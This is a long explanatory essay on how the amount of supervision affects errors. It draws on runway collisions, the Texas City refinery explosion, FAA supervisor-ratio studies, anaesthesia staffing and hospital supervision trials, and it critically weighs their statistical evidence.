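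Several defences outside the tower staff's control also failed. Red lights on the taxiway were warning the truck not to enter the runway. One of the firefighters heard the first order to stop but did not realise it was for his truck. The Spokesman-Review's *Communication failures played role in deadly crash at LaGuardia, NTSB says* reports that the airport's surveillance system gave no warning because the fire trucks had no transponders to identify them. Homendy warned early in the investigation against blaming the controllers or assuming they were distracted.

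### Earlier cases of supervisors with other jobs

In a 1981 letter, the NTSB described a tower supervisor who was working a control position in heavy traffic and could not supervise at all, with nobody nearby to help. The board still considered such concurrent supervision acceptable in some traffic conditions. Thirty years later, in its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), it asked the FAA to prohibit the practice.

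One case in the 2011 letter closely resembles LaGuardia. In August 2008 a controller at Reading, Pennsylvania, cleared a small jet to land, then allowed a tractor to cross the same runway, and the two collided. The controller-in-charge was separating other aircraft at a radar screen and couldn't watch the airfield. A manager was on duty too, but he was doing office work in another room because the tower already had someone in charge.

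At Washington's Dulles airport in 2007, two controllers took turns taking two-hour breaks overnight, against the tower's policy. This left one person doing every job and supervising himself. He cleared a plane to take off from a closed runway, and it missed a survey crew's vehicle by about 600 feet.

In all but one of the events in the letter, enough qualified people were on duty for one of them to act only as supervisor. The FAA recommended in its rules that supervisors do front-line work only at times such as periods of low activity. The NTSB thought it unrealistic to expect controllers to predict those periods consistently. Late-night traffic at LaGuardia was more than double the schedule, which supports the NTSB's objection.

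But a complete ban would be expensive. A tower with two controllers on duty at night would need a third, who might have little to do for most of the shift. The letter doesn't estimate how many accidents a ban would prevent, and it covers only cases where something had gone wrong.

### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall distillation tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes serious failures of supervision and staffing.

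The supervisor who had experience with the unit left shortly before 11 am for a family medical emergency, more than two hours before the explosion. BP's safety guidelines required experienced supervision during a start-up, but nobody with the right experience took over. Another supervisor was on site, but he was busy with a different unit and knew little about this one.

One control room operator was running three process units. A staffing assessment had recommended an extra operator for start-ups, but BP did not provide one. The CSB concluded that the operators were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

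An experienced supervisor might not have prevented the accident. The level instrument showed the liquid below ten feet and falling when it was actually above 150 feet, and a separate high-level alarm didn't sound. Anyone who trusted the display would have seen nothing wrong, though an expert might have asked where three hours of incoming liquid had gone. The experienced supervisor was also on site when the filling began, about an hour before he left, and did not correct it. He had missed the handover from the night shift, which the CSB found was poor anyway.

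Better supervision would not have removed the other hazards. The overflow went into an old vent system that released it into the open air. BP had also put temporary trailers close to the unit, and the people who died were contractors working in or near them. With no trailers nearby, the same explosion would probably have killed far fewer people.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

| | Texas City | LaGuardia | Washington |
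|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's situation | Left the site, with no experienced replacement | Coordinating an emergency and responsible for ground traffic | In position, but unaware of the traffic |
| Remedy that fits | A qualified replacement, or a pause in the start-up | Another person to take over supervision or the emergency | Regular breaks and a prompt to reassess the traffic |
| Remedy that would probably not have helped | A time limit for the supervisor who left | Time limits, since both controllers were early in their shifts | More staff, since enough were already on duty |

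Texas City had a supervisor on site, so a rule requiring only that would not have helped. The rule would also have to require that the supervisor has experience of the particular unit, and specify what happens if the supervisor leaves. The safest response is to stop the start-up until a replacement arrives, but that reduces production, so a crew under pressure is likely to be reluctant to do it. Managers should make clear in advance that the crew may stop.

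When a supervisor is busy with other work, a second person has to be close enough to take over. At Reading, the tower could have called in the manager from the office. LaGuardia had nobody else in the tower, so the options were a third person on the shift, a way to call one in quickly, or less traffic during the emergency. Telling the controller-in-charge to pay more attention would not have helped, because they didn't have time to do so.

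Supervisors need breaks to stay attentive, but a break can leave no one free to supervise. In August 2009 a helicopter and a small plane collided over the Hudson River, killing everyone on board both aircraft. At Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, which had been handling the plane, the supervisor and another controller qualified to take charge were on break at the same time. The controller left in charge was also directing traffic, and he made an unrelated phone call that distracted him. Strict time limits for supervisors could make such gaps more common unless someone who isn't directing traffic covers each break. In its recommendation, the NTSB does ask the FAA to help towers adapt the limits to their staffing.

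A risk assessment tool is worth having in addition to time limits because it could catch a mistaken belief that even a rested supervisor might hold. It works only if the supervisor uses it when traffic changes. If the Washington supervisor had filled in a form while believing there was one helicopter at a time, the form would have contained the same mistake. A display that counted the aircraft automatically would be less prone to this error.

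### What accident reports leave out

Accident reports can show how an arrangement contributed to harm, but not how often the same arrangement passes without harm. As with controllers' errors in quiet periods, we need a rate per hour. If Washington's tower combined the two positions for 90% of its hours, then, all else being equal, 90% of accidents would happen in those hours even if combining them made no difference to safety. If combining them doubled the risk per hour, the share would be about 95%, and a single accident can't show which of these cases is true.

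The NTSB's finding doesn't depend on this comparison, because its investigators reconstructed what the controller was doing in the final minutes. That reconstruction is good evidence that his workload contributed to this accident. But they could not use it to estimate how many accidents other towers would avoid by staffing the positions separately, or how much risk remains when traffic is light. Statistical studies of tower supervisors try to answer questions like these by including ordinary shifts as well as accidents.

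The Texas City refinery had useful records of earlier start-ups before the explosion. The CSB examined 19 start-ups of the same tower over the previous five years and found abnormally high pressures and liquid levels in most of them. BP had not investigated these start-ups as near misses. None had ended in disaster, so a record of accidents would have made them look safe.

Washington's tower had no equivalent record because nobody had to log when the positions were combined. The NTSB has recommended that every American tower record when and why a supervisor combines another position with local control or takes on a control position. If the FAA adopts this, researchers could compare the rate of close calls between hours when positions were combined and hours with similar traffic when they were separate.

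## Do more supervisors mean fewer errors?

Several studies have found more errors or complications where each supervisor covers more people, but none shows convincingly that the difference in supervision was the cause. Much of the evidence comes from American air traffic control, where the FAA decided in 1998 to cut its supervisors by almost a third. A study of surgery has far more data, but the effect of supervision is hard to separate from everything else that happens on a busy day.

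### The plan to cut supervisors

In June 1998 the FAA had 14,726 controllers and 2,097 supervisors, or about seven controllers for each supervisor. That summer it agreed with the controllers' union to move towards ten. According to *Staffing* (1998), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, this meant losing about 600 supervisors by not replacing those who left. The savings would help pay for a new pay system for controllers.

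Controllers-in-charge would cover for the missing supervisors, for 10% extra pay while they did the job. Before the agreement, they could already split or combine positions and start emergency procedures. They were not responsible for correcting a colleague's instructions on the spot, which is one of the main ways a supervisor can prevent an error. The auditors concluded that the cuts would not harm safety if the FAA first gave controllers-in-charge the training and authority to correct colleagues' instructions. According to *Air Traffic Control* (2001), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the FAA had selected about 55% of its controllers for the role by 2001.

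The ratio counts only official supervisors, so 10:1 doesn't mean that each person in charge watches ten controllers. Suppose a shift has 14 controllers and two supervisors. If one supervisor retires and a controller takes over as controller-in-charge, two people still supervise, but the ratio doubles from 7:1 to 14:1. If the controller-in-charge also has to direct traffic, the shift has less supervision than before, but the ratio is still 14:1.

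### Comparing radar centres

Studies before the agreement gave mixed results. In 1995 the Center for Naval Analyses, a research contractor, examined errors at en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. It found little correlation between the supervisor ratio and the error rate, and concluded that the number of errors depended mainly on how complex the airspace was.

A second CNA report, a year later, reached a different conclusion. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, it attributed a 4 to 14% rise in errors at these centres between 1992 and 1995 to cuts in supervisors. Schroeder and colleagues also give a figure of 14% from this report, but theirs is the share of the variation in errors that the decline in supervisors explained, not the size of the rise.

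The cuts ranged from about 11% of supervisors at the Atlanta centre to nearly 40% at Salt Lake City. CNA found no clear relationship between supervisor numbers and errors at airport towers, but towers had lost fewer supervisors, so any effect would have been harder to detect.

The best-known result came after the agreement, from Broach and Dollar (2002). Their paper, *Relationship of Employee Attitudes and Supervisor-Controller Ratio to En Route Operational Error*, compared 21 en route centres in 1997 and 2000, giving 42 observations. Centres with one supervisor for every six or seven controllers had lower error rates than centres with one for every eight to ten.

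Broach and Dollar also took account of how staff rated their equipment and the way managers handled performance. The standardised coefficient for the supervisor ratio was then -0.395, so a centre whose ratio was one standard deviation higher had an error rate about 0.4 standard deviations lower. One standard deviation in the ratio is roughly the difference between seven controllers per supervisor and six. The matching difference in errors is about 0.26 per 100,000 operations, compared with an average of 1.21.

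The same regression has an unstandardised coefficient of -13.4. This implies that the 1998 agreement's change from seven controllers per supervisor to ten would add 13.4 × (1/7 − 1/10), or about 0.58 errors per 100,000 operations, which is nearly half the average rate. That seems too large to accept without question, especially as the CNA estimate for the earlier cuts was 14% at most.

The result looks more certain than it is because the 42 observations come from only 21 centres, each measured in both 1997 and 2000. A centre with difficult airspace in 1997 almost certainly still had it in 2000, so the second year adds less information than the calculation assumes. A few unusual centres could also strongly influence the result. The highest supervisor ratio was 0.22, four standard deviations above the average of 0.14.

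The staff survey is another weakness, since only 41% of staff at the centres responded in 1997 and 33% in 2000. The supervisor ratio came from personnel records, so the low response doesn't affect it directly. But if discontented staff were more likely to answer at some centres than at others, the adjustment for attitudes could be wrong.

Changes over time could also explain the link between supervisor ratios and errors. Errors across the FAA rose by 51% between the 1996 and 2000 financial years, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Actions to Reduce Operational Errors and Deviations Have Not Been Effective* (2000). Broach and Dollar put data from 1997 and 2000 into one regression without adjusting for the year. Suppose that every centre had a supervisor ratio of 0.15 and one error per 100,000 operations in 1997, and that by 2000 growing traffic had raised the error rate to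 1.4 while retirements had cut the ratio to 0.13. The regression would show a perfect relationship between the ratio and the error rate, even if the missing supervisors had caused none of the extra errors.

This explanation works only if ratios fell between the two years. They may not have fallen much, because the FAA did not start to allow the planned cuts until January 2001, according to GAO. In that case the study mostly compares centres with each other. The 1995 report had found that complex airspace was the main source of errors, but Broach and Dollar did not measure complexity. If centres with complex airspace also had fewer supervisors per controller, they would have more errors even if supervision had no effect.

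Both problems are examples of confounding, in which something else affects both the amount of supervision and the number of errors. Other influences can change the number of errors substantially. Between 1997 and 1998, errors at towers and approach control facilities rose by 20% in four FAA regions and fell by 22% in four others, although the DOT Office of Inspector General found one supervisor for every six controllers in both groups in both years.

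### Dedicated and concurrent supervisors at 40 airports

Öztürk asked more specifically whether airports have fewer runway incursions when the tower has a dedicated supervisor. An incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway or its protected area. The study covers 40 large American airports from September 2023 to November 2024. They had 317 incursions in about 14.5 million landings and take-offs, or about one in every 46,000.

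The study assumes that someone was always in charge, so it compares dedicated supervisors with concurrent ones, like the controller-in-charge at LaGuardia. A dedicated supervisor could be a professional manager or a controller-in-charge who was not handling traffic. The staffing records did not show when professional managers were on duty, so Öztürk inferred it from the absence of a concurrent supervisor. An hour counted as having a dedicated supervisor if one was available for more than 80% of it.

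Towers are more likely to use concurrent supervisors at quiet times or when they are short of staff, so simply comparing the two kinds of hour would be misleading. Öztürk therefore built a two-part model. The first part estimates how much traffic each tower usually handles, given the number of controllers, the runway layout, the visibility, and whether it is day or night. It then rates the workload in each hour by comparing the actual traffic with that estimate. For example, if Boston's tower handled 15 landings when the model's median estimate was 15, its workload for landings was at the 50th percentile.

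The second part estimates the chance of an incursion per landing or take-off. It starts with a baseline for the airport and adjusts it for darkness, visibility, workload, the number of landings and take-offs, and how rarely the tower uses the runway layout. The model allows these effects to differ between dedicated and concurrent supervisors, so it can estimate where a dedicated supervisor helps most.

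The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and uses the data to narrow that range. This suits rare events, but it can't make up for missing information. Even if the 317 incursions came from two equal and otherwise identical sets of hours, a study of this size would reliably detect only a reduction of about a quarter or more.

### What the airport study found

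Dedicated supervisors showed the clearest benefit in rare runway layouts, which towers use in unusual weather or while changing from one common layout to another. The rarest layouts roughly doubled the odds of an incursion with a concurrent supervisor, but raised them by about 35% with a dedicated one. The risk in those layouts was therefore about 33% lower with a dedicated supervisor.

The benefit shrinks quickly as a layout becomes more familiar. The model gives a layout a rarity score of 1 if the tower uses it in 1% of hours or fewer, 0.5 if it uses it in 2%, and so on. Applying the estimated effect to these scores gives the following reductions:

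| Share of hours in which the tower uses the layout | Rarity score | Lower risk with a dedicated supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 1 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 18% |
| 5% | 0.2 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1% |

The pattern makes sense, because controllers have had less practice with rare layouts and may benefit more from someone who can stand back and advise them. But the model assumes that the effect follows the rarity score, so the lower rows are not separate measurements. The 33% is also the difference between two uncertain estimates.

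Except in rare layouts, a dedicated supervisor made little difference to the basic risk of an incursion. Incursions became more likely as landings increased. The rise was slightly less steep with a dedicated supervisor, but Öztürk thinks this difference could be due to chance.

The study found no clear relationship between workload and incursions, but workload could still matter because the model averages it over an hour. At Washington in January 2025, the controller's workload changed within minutes, and an hourly average would have hidden most of that change. The measure also leaves out which positions were open and whether one controller took over from another during the hour.

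Unexpectedly, as the number of take-offs rose, incursions became slightly more likely with a dedicated supervisor but less likely with a concurrent one. Dedicated supervisors may distract controllers at busy times, or controllers may be less careful when they trust someone else to catch mistakes. Öztürk cites a survey of 49 staff at a European air traffic service in which high trust in supervisors was associated with less safety-minded behaviour.

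A factor missing from the model is at least as likely an explanation. If towers put a dedicated supervisor on duty when they expect a difficult departure period, the supervisor will be present when the risk is higher without having caused it. Öztürk suggests hidden confounding or chance as explanations, but considers the effect too strong to ignore.

The study may also understate how much supervisors help, because it counts incursions caused by pilots. A tower supervisor may have no chance to stop a pilot who misses a turn and rolls onto a runway. If half of all incursions were beyond the tower's influence, a supervisor who prevented 30% of the rest would reduce the total by only 15%.

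### Why a 20 to 40% reduction adds up to 1%

Öztürk used the model to simulate extra dedicated supervision at the nine airports where it seemed most likely to help. The simulation added supervisors only in the riskiest quarter of hours, and only when the model gave at least a 75% chance that they would reduce the risk. In those hours the risk of an incursion fell by 20 to 40%, depending on the airport.

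The nine airports had 87 incursions during the 14-month study. In the simulation, adding 988 hours of dedicated supervision, an increase of 3%, prevented about one incursion, or 1%. The 95% interval runs from 4.2 fewer incursions to 0.8 more, so the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The overall reduction is so small because few incursions happen in the selected hours:

Overall reduction = share of incursions in the selected hours × reduction in those hours

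If supervisors cut the risk by 30% and this prevented one incursion, about 3.3 incursions would have happened in the selected hours without them. That is about 4% of the 87, so cutting the risk by 30% in those hours would have reduced the total by only about 1%. Even preventing every incursion in those hours would have reduced it by only about 4%.

If the model is right, the added hours were still well chosen. They make up just over 1% of all hours at these airports, so an incursion was about three times as likely in one of them as in an average hour. A tower could get a similar benefit without hiring anyone by moving supervisors from hours when they make little difference, though Öztürk has not yet simulated this.

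At most of the 40 airports, dedicated supervisors were on duty less often in the riskier hours than overall. Atlanta had one in 60% of all hours but only 43% of the hours when the model predicted a high risk and a likely benefit. This fits the idea that supervision becomes scarcer when people need it more, but part of the pattern could come from the model itself. If the model rates an hour as riskier because the supervisor is concurrent, hours without a dedicated supervisor will tend to appear among the riskiest.

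The hours listed for the 40 airports add up to 350,013, but the model of incursions used only 94,960 (27%), and Öztürk doesn't explain why. If the missing hours were a random selection, the model would have been based on only about 86 incursions, and its estimates would be less precise than you would expect from a study of 317 incursions. If Öztürk kept every incursion and dropped only hours without one, the model would greatly overestimate the risk. That seems less likely because its typical estimate, about two incursions per 100,000 operations, is close to the rate in the full data.

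The simulation seems to have used more hours than the model did. Its nine airports had 33,893 hours of dedicated supervision before the simulation added any, while an even share of the model's hours would give them only about 21,000 hours of any kind. Other researchers would need to know how Öztürk selected the hours before relying on the exact figures.

### Anaesthetists covering several operations

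A much larger study comes from surgery. In many American hospitals, an anaesthesiologist directs the anaesthesia for several operations at once, while another anaesthesia clinician stays with each patient. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) covered about 579,000 patients at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017.

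The researchers calculated how many operations the anaesthesiologist covered on average during each patient's surgery. For example, if an anaesthesiologist covered two operations during the first hour of a two-hour procedure and four during the second, the average would be three. This average is closer to what the patient experienced than a hospital-wide staffing ratio. The researchers then matched similar patients and counted those who died within 30 days or had a major complication.

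| Average number of operations covered | Deaths or major complications | Relative increase | Extra patients harmed, if supervision is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 5.06% | – | – |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 5.25% | 4% | 1 in 530 |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 5.75% | 14% | 1 in 145 |

The same result sounds larger as a 14% increase than as an increase of 0.69 percentage points. The absolute figure is more useful for deciding on staffing, because a hospital can compare it with the cost of more anaesthesiologists. Having each anaesthesiologist supervise two operations instead of four would require twice as many of them. If they are scarce, the hospital might have to delay operations, which could harm other patients.

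This study covered roughly 30,000 deaths and complications, compared with 317 incursions in the airport study, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger increase. Confounding could still contribute, because anaesthesiologists may cover more operations on days when the whole hospital is stretched, and many complications develop on the ward after surgery. Kc and Terwiesch found more deaths after periods of overwork in a heart surgery unit, which may have had nothing to do with anaesthesia.

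An invented example shows roughly how strong the confounding would have to be. Suppose that 4.5% of patients die or have a major complication when the ward has enough nurses and 6.5% when it doesn't, however many operations the anaesthesiologist covers. The first group's rate of 5.06% would then require 28% of its patients to go to short-staffed wards, the second group's 5.25% would require 37.5%, and the third group's 5.75% would require 62.5%. A difference between 28% and 37.5% is plausible, so confounding could explain the 4% increase. Explaining the 14% increase would take a much larger imbalance, or several smaller ones together.

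Confounding could also hide some of the harm. If an anaesthesiologist takes on fewer other operations when a patient is very ill, the sickest patients tend to get the closest supervision, which makes close supervision look more dangerous than it is. Matching patients by recorded illnesses reduces this problem, but a doctor may notice signs of danger that nobody records in the database.

The result is still better evidence than the comparison of radar centres that supervision ratios matter. The risk rose steadily with the number of operations, and the researchers measured the supervisor's load during each operation. But the result applies to supervisors who direct several patients' care and have to be present at critical moments, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a control tower.

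### What a ratio can tell a manager

Managers can use a ratio to plan how many supervisors to employ and to spot a centre that has far fewer supervisors than others with similar traffic and airspace. But neither a ratio nor a record of who was on duty shows whether the supervisor is paying attention. A study like Öztürk's would have counted the hour of the Washington collision as well supervised, because the tower had a dedicated supervisor.

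Ratios also don't show how supervisors see their job. According to Schroeder and colleagues, the second CNA report found that supervisors at en route centres who put more weight on managing staff and overseeing the operation had fewer errors under their supervision. How supervisors said they divided their time was not significantly related to errors. The first finding is only a correlation, and supervisors in calmer areas may have different priorities. But two centres with the same ratio could have quite different supervision.

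The FAA's cuts could have provided a better test than any of the studies of air traffic control. Supervisors retired or left at different times in different places, often for reasons unrelated to the next year's traffic. Researchers could have compared the change in errors at each facility that lost a supervisor with the change over the same period at similar facilities that had not yet lost one. This would have accounted for both lasting differences between facilities and the national rise in errors. Assigning supervision at random, as a hospital trial of closer supervision by physicians did, would be better still.

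The FAA told its facilities to monitor the effects of using more controllers-in-charge, but GAO found that 5 of the 12 facilities it visited had no measures for doing this. The FAA reported that no controller-in-charge had caused or contributed to an error. This was weak reassurance, because the risk of not having a supervisor is that nobody catches other people's errors. The DOT Office of Inspector General had also found in 1998 that the FAA's error investigations did not identify whether the lack of a supervisor had contributed.

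## What does too much supervision cost?

Closer supervision can prevent errors, but it also has drawbacks. Suppose the senior doctor in the emergency department stands beside one of the four junior doctors for a whole evening. The other three juniors have nobody to ask. The supervised junior may check less carefully, expecting the senior doctor to catch mistakes, and gets less practice making decisions alone. The senior doctor may start treating the patients and lose track of the rest of the department.

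### Relying on someone else to catch the error

People may take less care when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. In a laboratory experiment reported in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automated system less when a partner was also responsible for checking it.

A second checker can still be worth having. If two careful people each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. If each relies on the other and misses 20%, together they miss 4%, still less than one careful person would. Each would have to miss about 32% before the pair did worse than one careful person working alone. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same errors, for example because they learned the same wrong dose.

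In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass and colleagues (2018) had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, with two errors planted. With a single check, 54% noticed that a vial held the wrong drug, compared with 100% with a double check. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%, though that difference could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show how carefully nurses do a double check when they have already done many that shift.

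Reliance does more harm when the supervisor checks only part of the work. Suppose the junior doctors make 20 serious errors per 1,000 decisions when they work alone, but 30 when they expect the senior doctor to check. The senior doctor catches 80% of the errors in the decisions they review. On a quiet afternoon, the senior doctor reviews everything, and only 6 errors per 1,000 decisions get through. In the busy evening, the senior doctor has time to review only five decisions in twelve, and 20 errors get through, as many as with no supervisor. With a longer queue, the supervision would do more harm than good unless the juniors realised that most of their decisions were going unchecked. The senior doctor would catch more errors by picking out the riskiest decisions to review.

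Direct evidence about reliance on supervisors is very weak. Schopf, Stouten and Schaufeli (2021), in *The role of leadership in air traffic safety employees' safety behavior*, invited 287 staff at a European air traffic service to rate their supervisor and their own behaviour on five consecutive shifts. They measured how much staff took the initiative on safety, for example by helping colleagues to work safely, raising concerns and suggesting safer methods. For each extra point of trust in the supervisor on a seven-point scale, initiative was 0.37 points lower on a five-point scale. Staff may believe that a trustworthy supervisor will take care of everything, which might also explain the tower study's odd result on take-offs.

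Only 49 people gave usable answers and four completed all five shifts, so the analysis covers a single shift. Without adjustment, trust and initiative had almost no correlation (-0.02). The negative link appeared only when Schopf and colleagues adjusted for three other ratings of the supervisor. One of those ratings overlapped so much with trust that a sample of 49 is hardly enough to separate the two. They also tested eight links between leadership and behaviour. If none were real and the tests were independent, chance would still produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

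The survey found no significant link between trust and how well staff followed procedures, and it didn't count errors. Its results justify a larger study, but they don't give managers a reason to want less trustworthy supervisors.

### Closer supervision on hospital rounds

Junior doctors learn partly by running the morning round, where the team discusses each patient and decides what to do. The attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patients, can join the round or leave the juniors to run it. *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety* (Finn, Metlay and colleagues, 2018) compared these two arrangements in a nine-month randomised trial at a large teaching hospital.

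Each of 22 attending physicians spent two weeks on closer supervision and two weeks on standard supervision, in random order. Because every physician did both, the comparison doesn't depend on differences in their strictness or skill. During closer supervision, they joined the round for patients already in hospital. During standard supervision, they were available but didn't join that round, and they discussed and examined the patients separately, according to Physician's Weekly's *Effects of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision*. The trial covered 1,259 patients and 5,772 patient-days.

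| | Standard supervision | Closer supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors per 1,000 patient-days (95% interval) | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Time spent discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns spent speaking (95% interval) | 64 minutes (60 to 68) | 55 minutes (49 to 60) |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
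| Residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

Interns are doctors in their first year of training, and the residents in the last row were further along.

The error rate was 15% lower with closer supervision, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If closer supervision had no effect, a trial like this would still find a difference at least that large about one time in five. A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% interval from about 42 fewer errors per 1,000 patient-days to about 9 more. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from a reduction of almost 40% to a small increase, so it doesn't show that closer supervision had no benefit. Reliably detecting a true 15% reduction would take about five times as much data.

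In a review of the trial, *No reduction in medical errors with increased direct supervision of resident teams*, Kulkarni concludes that "the jury is still out" on how much direct supervision these teams need. That is a fairer summary than the review's title. The trial also found no significant difference in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay, but deaths and transfers are much rarer than errors, so it had even less chance of detecting an effect on them.

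The clearest effect was on the junior doctors. Interns spoke for nine minutes less, or about 14%, although the discussion took just as long. The study doesn't show whether they learned less as a result or learned more by listening to an expert, because Finn and colleagues measured how autonomous the juniors felt and how long they spoke, not how well they later made decisions alone. MDedge, a medical news service, points out that the hospital's training programme emphasised autonomy, so its doctors may have minded losing it more than others would.

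### A specialist in the unit at night

Another trial tested closer supervision of the care of very sick patients. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013), in *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, studied a 24-bed unit in Philadelphia for a year. In randomly chosen weeks, an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) was in the unit from 7 pm to 7 am and took charge of the patients. In the other weeks, the residents on duty could telephone the daytime specialists at home.

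Among 1,598 patients, the specialist's presence made no significant difference to any outcome. Patients left intensive care 2% more slowly with a specialist there (95% interval from 12% slower to 9% faster). In the unit, 19% of patients died when a specialist had been there on their first night, compared with 18% when one had not. The interval for the relative risk of death runs from 0.90 to 1.28. The trial therefore makes a large improvement in length of stay unlikely, but it can't rule out a 10% reduction in deaths, or about one fewer death for every 56 patients.

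Kerlin and colleagues expected the specialist to help most with the sickest patients and when the residents were least experienced, but found no significant improvement in length of stay in either case. One of their explanations is that well-trained residents who can telephone a specialist already provide good care. The specialists at home received a median of two calls a night.

Both trials tested whether it helped to have a senior doctor in the room. The junior doctors in both could already reach a senior one, so neither trial compared supervision with no supervision. Diminishing returns could explain both results, since a senior doctor may catch the most dangerous mistake during the first telephone call, leaving less for a specialist at the bedside to find.

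The night-time trial also suggests that close supervision doesn't have to hinder learning. Most of the residents who answered a survey said the specialist allowed them appropriate autonomy and improved their education. The evidence is limited because only 41 of 91 replied and the questions were framed positively. Still, a resident may welcome help with a new, very sick patient at night but find the same doctor intrusive on a morning round with familiar patients.

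Adding supervisors can help trainees learn. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* describes a Los Angeles hospital that split some of its teams and gave each part its own attending physician, leaving two or three trainees per attending instead of five. The trainees rated their education more highly, and patients did about as well as before. A supervisor with fewer trainees has more time, and can use it to teach them or to make their decisions for them.

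### When the supervisor joins in

A supervisor who starts doing the work can stop overseeing the rest of it. ABS Group's *Too Much/Too Little Supervision*, a guide for accident investigators, gives the example of a supervisor whose crew were installing a computer system. He became so interested in the central unit that he picked up a screwdriver and helped. Nobody was overseeing the workers on another unit, who missed some important checks, and that unit failed when they started it.

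It is easy to understand why a supervisor who used to do the job well would start helping with it. The task is interesting, progress is visible, and the crew may be glad of the help. Watching people who are probably doing their work correctly offers none of these rewards.

The best evidence that too much supervision can do harm comes from accidents such as the runway collision at Reading, but these don't show how often a supervisor's help prevents an accident.

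ABS Group advises supervisors to put supervising ahead of helping with the job, while the Energy Institute allows a supervisor to take over from someone who can't cope. Both can be right. If a pump is leaking and only the supervisor can close the valve, they should tell someone else to watch the rest of the crew, close the valve, and hand the job back as soon as they can.

### Attention taken from elsewhere

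A trial of closer supervision usually measures its effect on the people who receive it, so it may miss harm to other wards or hospitals. Kerlin and colleagues warn that if wealthy hospitals hire specialists to work nights, poorer hospitals may lose specialists.

Adding a supervisor to a well-supervised unit could increase deaths overall if that supervisor comes from a unit with less supervision. Kerlin and colleagues describe an earlier observational study of 49 intensive care units. Night-time specialists were associated with lower death rates in the 22 units where specialists did not routinely treat patients during the day, but not in the 27 with strong daytime cover. If that difference is causal, moving a night-time specialist from a unit in the first group to one in the second would increase deaths, even though the unit that gained the specialist would look better staffed.

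The hospital round shows roughly how much time closer supervision takes. If it really prevents 16.5 errors per 1,000 patient-days, a team with ten patients would have about one fewer error every six days. Joining the round on all six days would take the attending physician about 20 hours. The extra time would be less than that, because attending physicians on standard supervision also discussed and examined these patients. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and what else the physician could do with it. Reviewing new patients in the emergency department might prevent more harm.

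Emergency physicians who supervise residents while treating their own patients may work less efficiently, according to *Association between independent practice time and patient outcomes in the emergency department*, a study of three hospitals in Taiwan. A supervisor who has to check everything may also check each item less carefully, as happens with approval fatigue.

### Recording everything a worker does

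Cameras, computer logs and vehicle trackers can record almost all of a person's work, far more than a supervisor could watch. In that respect, electronic monitoring is very intense supervision. But recording alone doesn't stop a mistake, and a supervisor may look at the recording only afterwards or not at all.

Recording more of people's work doesn't seem to make them do it better. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found that monitoring had an average correlation of -0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress. The correlation with stress is small. If half the workers were monitored, about 59% of the monitored workers would be more stressed than the average unmonitored worker, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

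*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) later reached similar conclusions from 94 samples. It also found that workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Much of this research comes from offices, call centres and laboratory tasks, so it may not apply to jobs where one mistake can kill someone.

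Monitoring can make safety-critical work safer if a supervisor uses the recordings to coach people. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*, Bell and colleagues (2017) fitted monitoring systems to 315 commercial vehicles. Drivers who saw only a warning light in the cab after a harsh manoeuvre did not reduce their risky driving significantly more than drivers who had no feedback. Risky driving did fall significantly more among drivers who had the light and also watched videos of their risky driving with a supervisor, who coached them. But coaching takes up the supervisor's time, so supervisors still have to choose which drivers to help.

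### When errors can kill

Some people will object that a junior doctor's autonomy matters very little compared with a patient's life. This is hard to dispute if autonomy only makes doctors enjoy their work more. A closely supervised doctor may be unhappy for two weeks, but an error can kill a patient.

The objection is weaker if juniors need to make decisions to become competent. Suppose very close supervision during training prevents six serious errors per doctor, and each doctor then works for 30 years. If the lost practice caused one extra serious error every five years, those six extra errors would cancel out the benefit. There would also be fewer people fit to supervise the next generation, which is already a concern on the North Sea platforms.

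No study described here has followed closely supervised trainees for long enough to show whether they become worse at deciding alone. Close supervision could even improve their judgment, because a trainee whose mistakes go uncorrected may repeat them for years. A hospital should therefore not leave a dangerous decision unchecked just because the trainee might learn from it.

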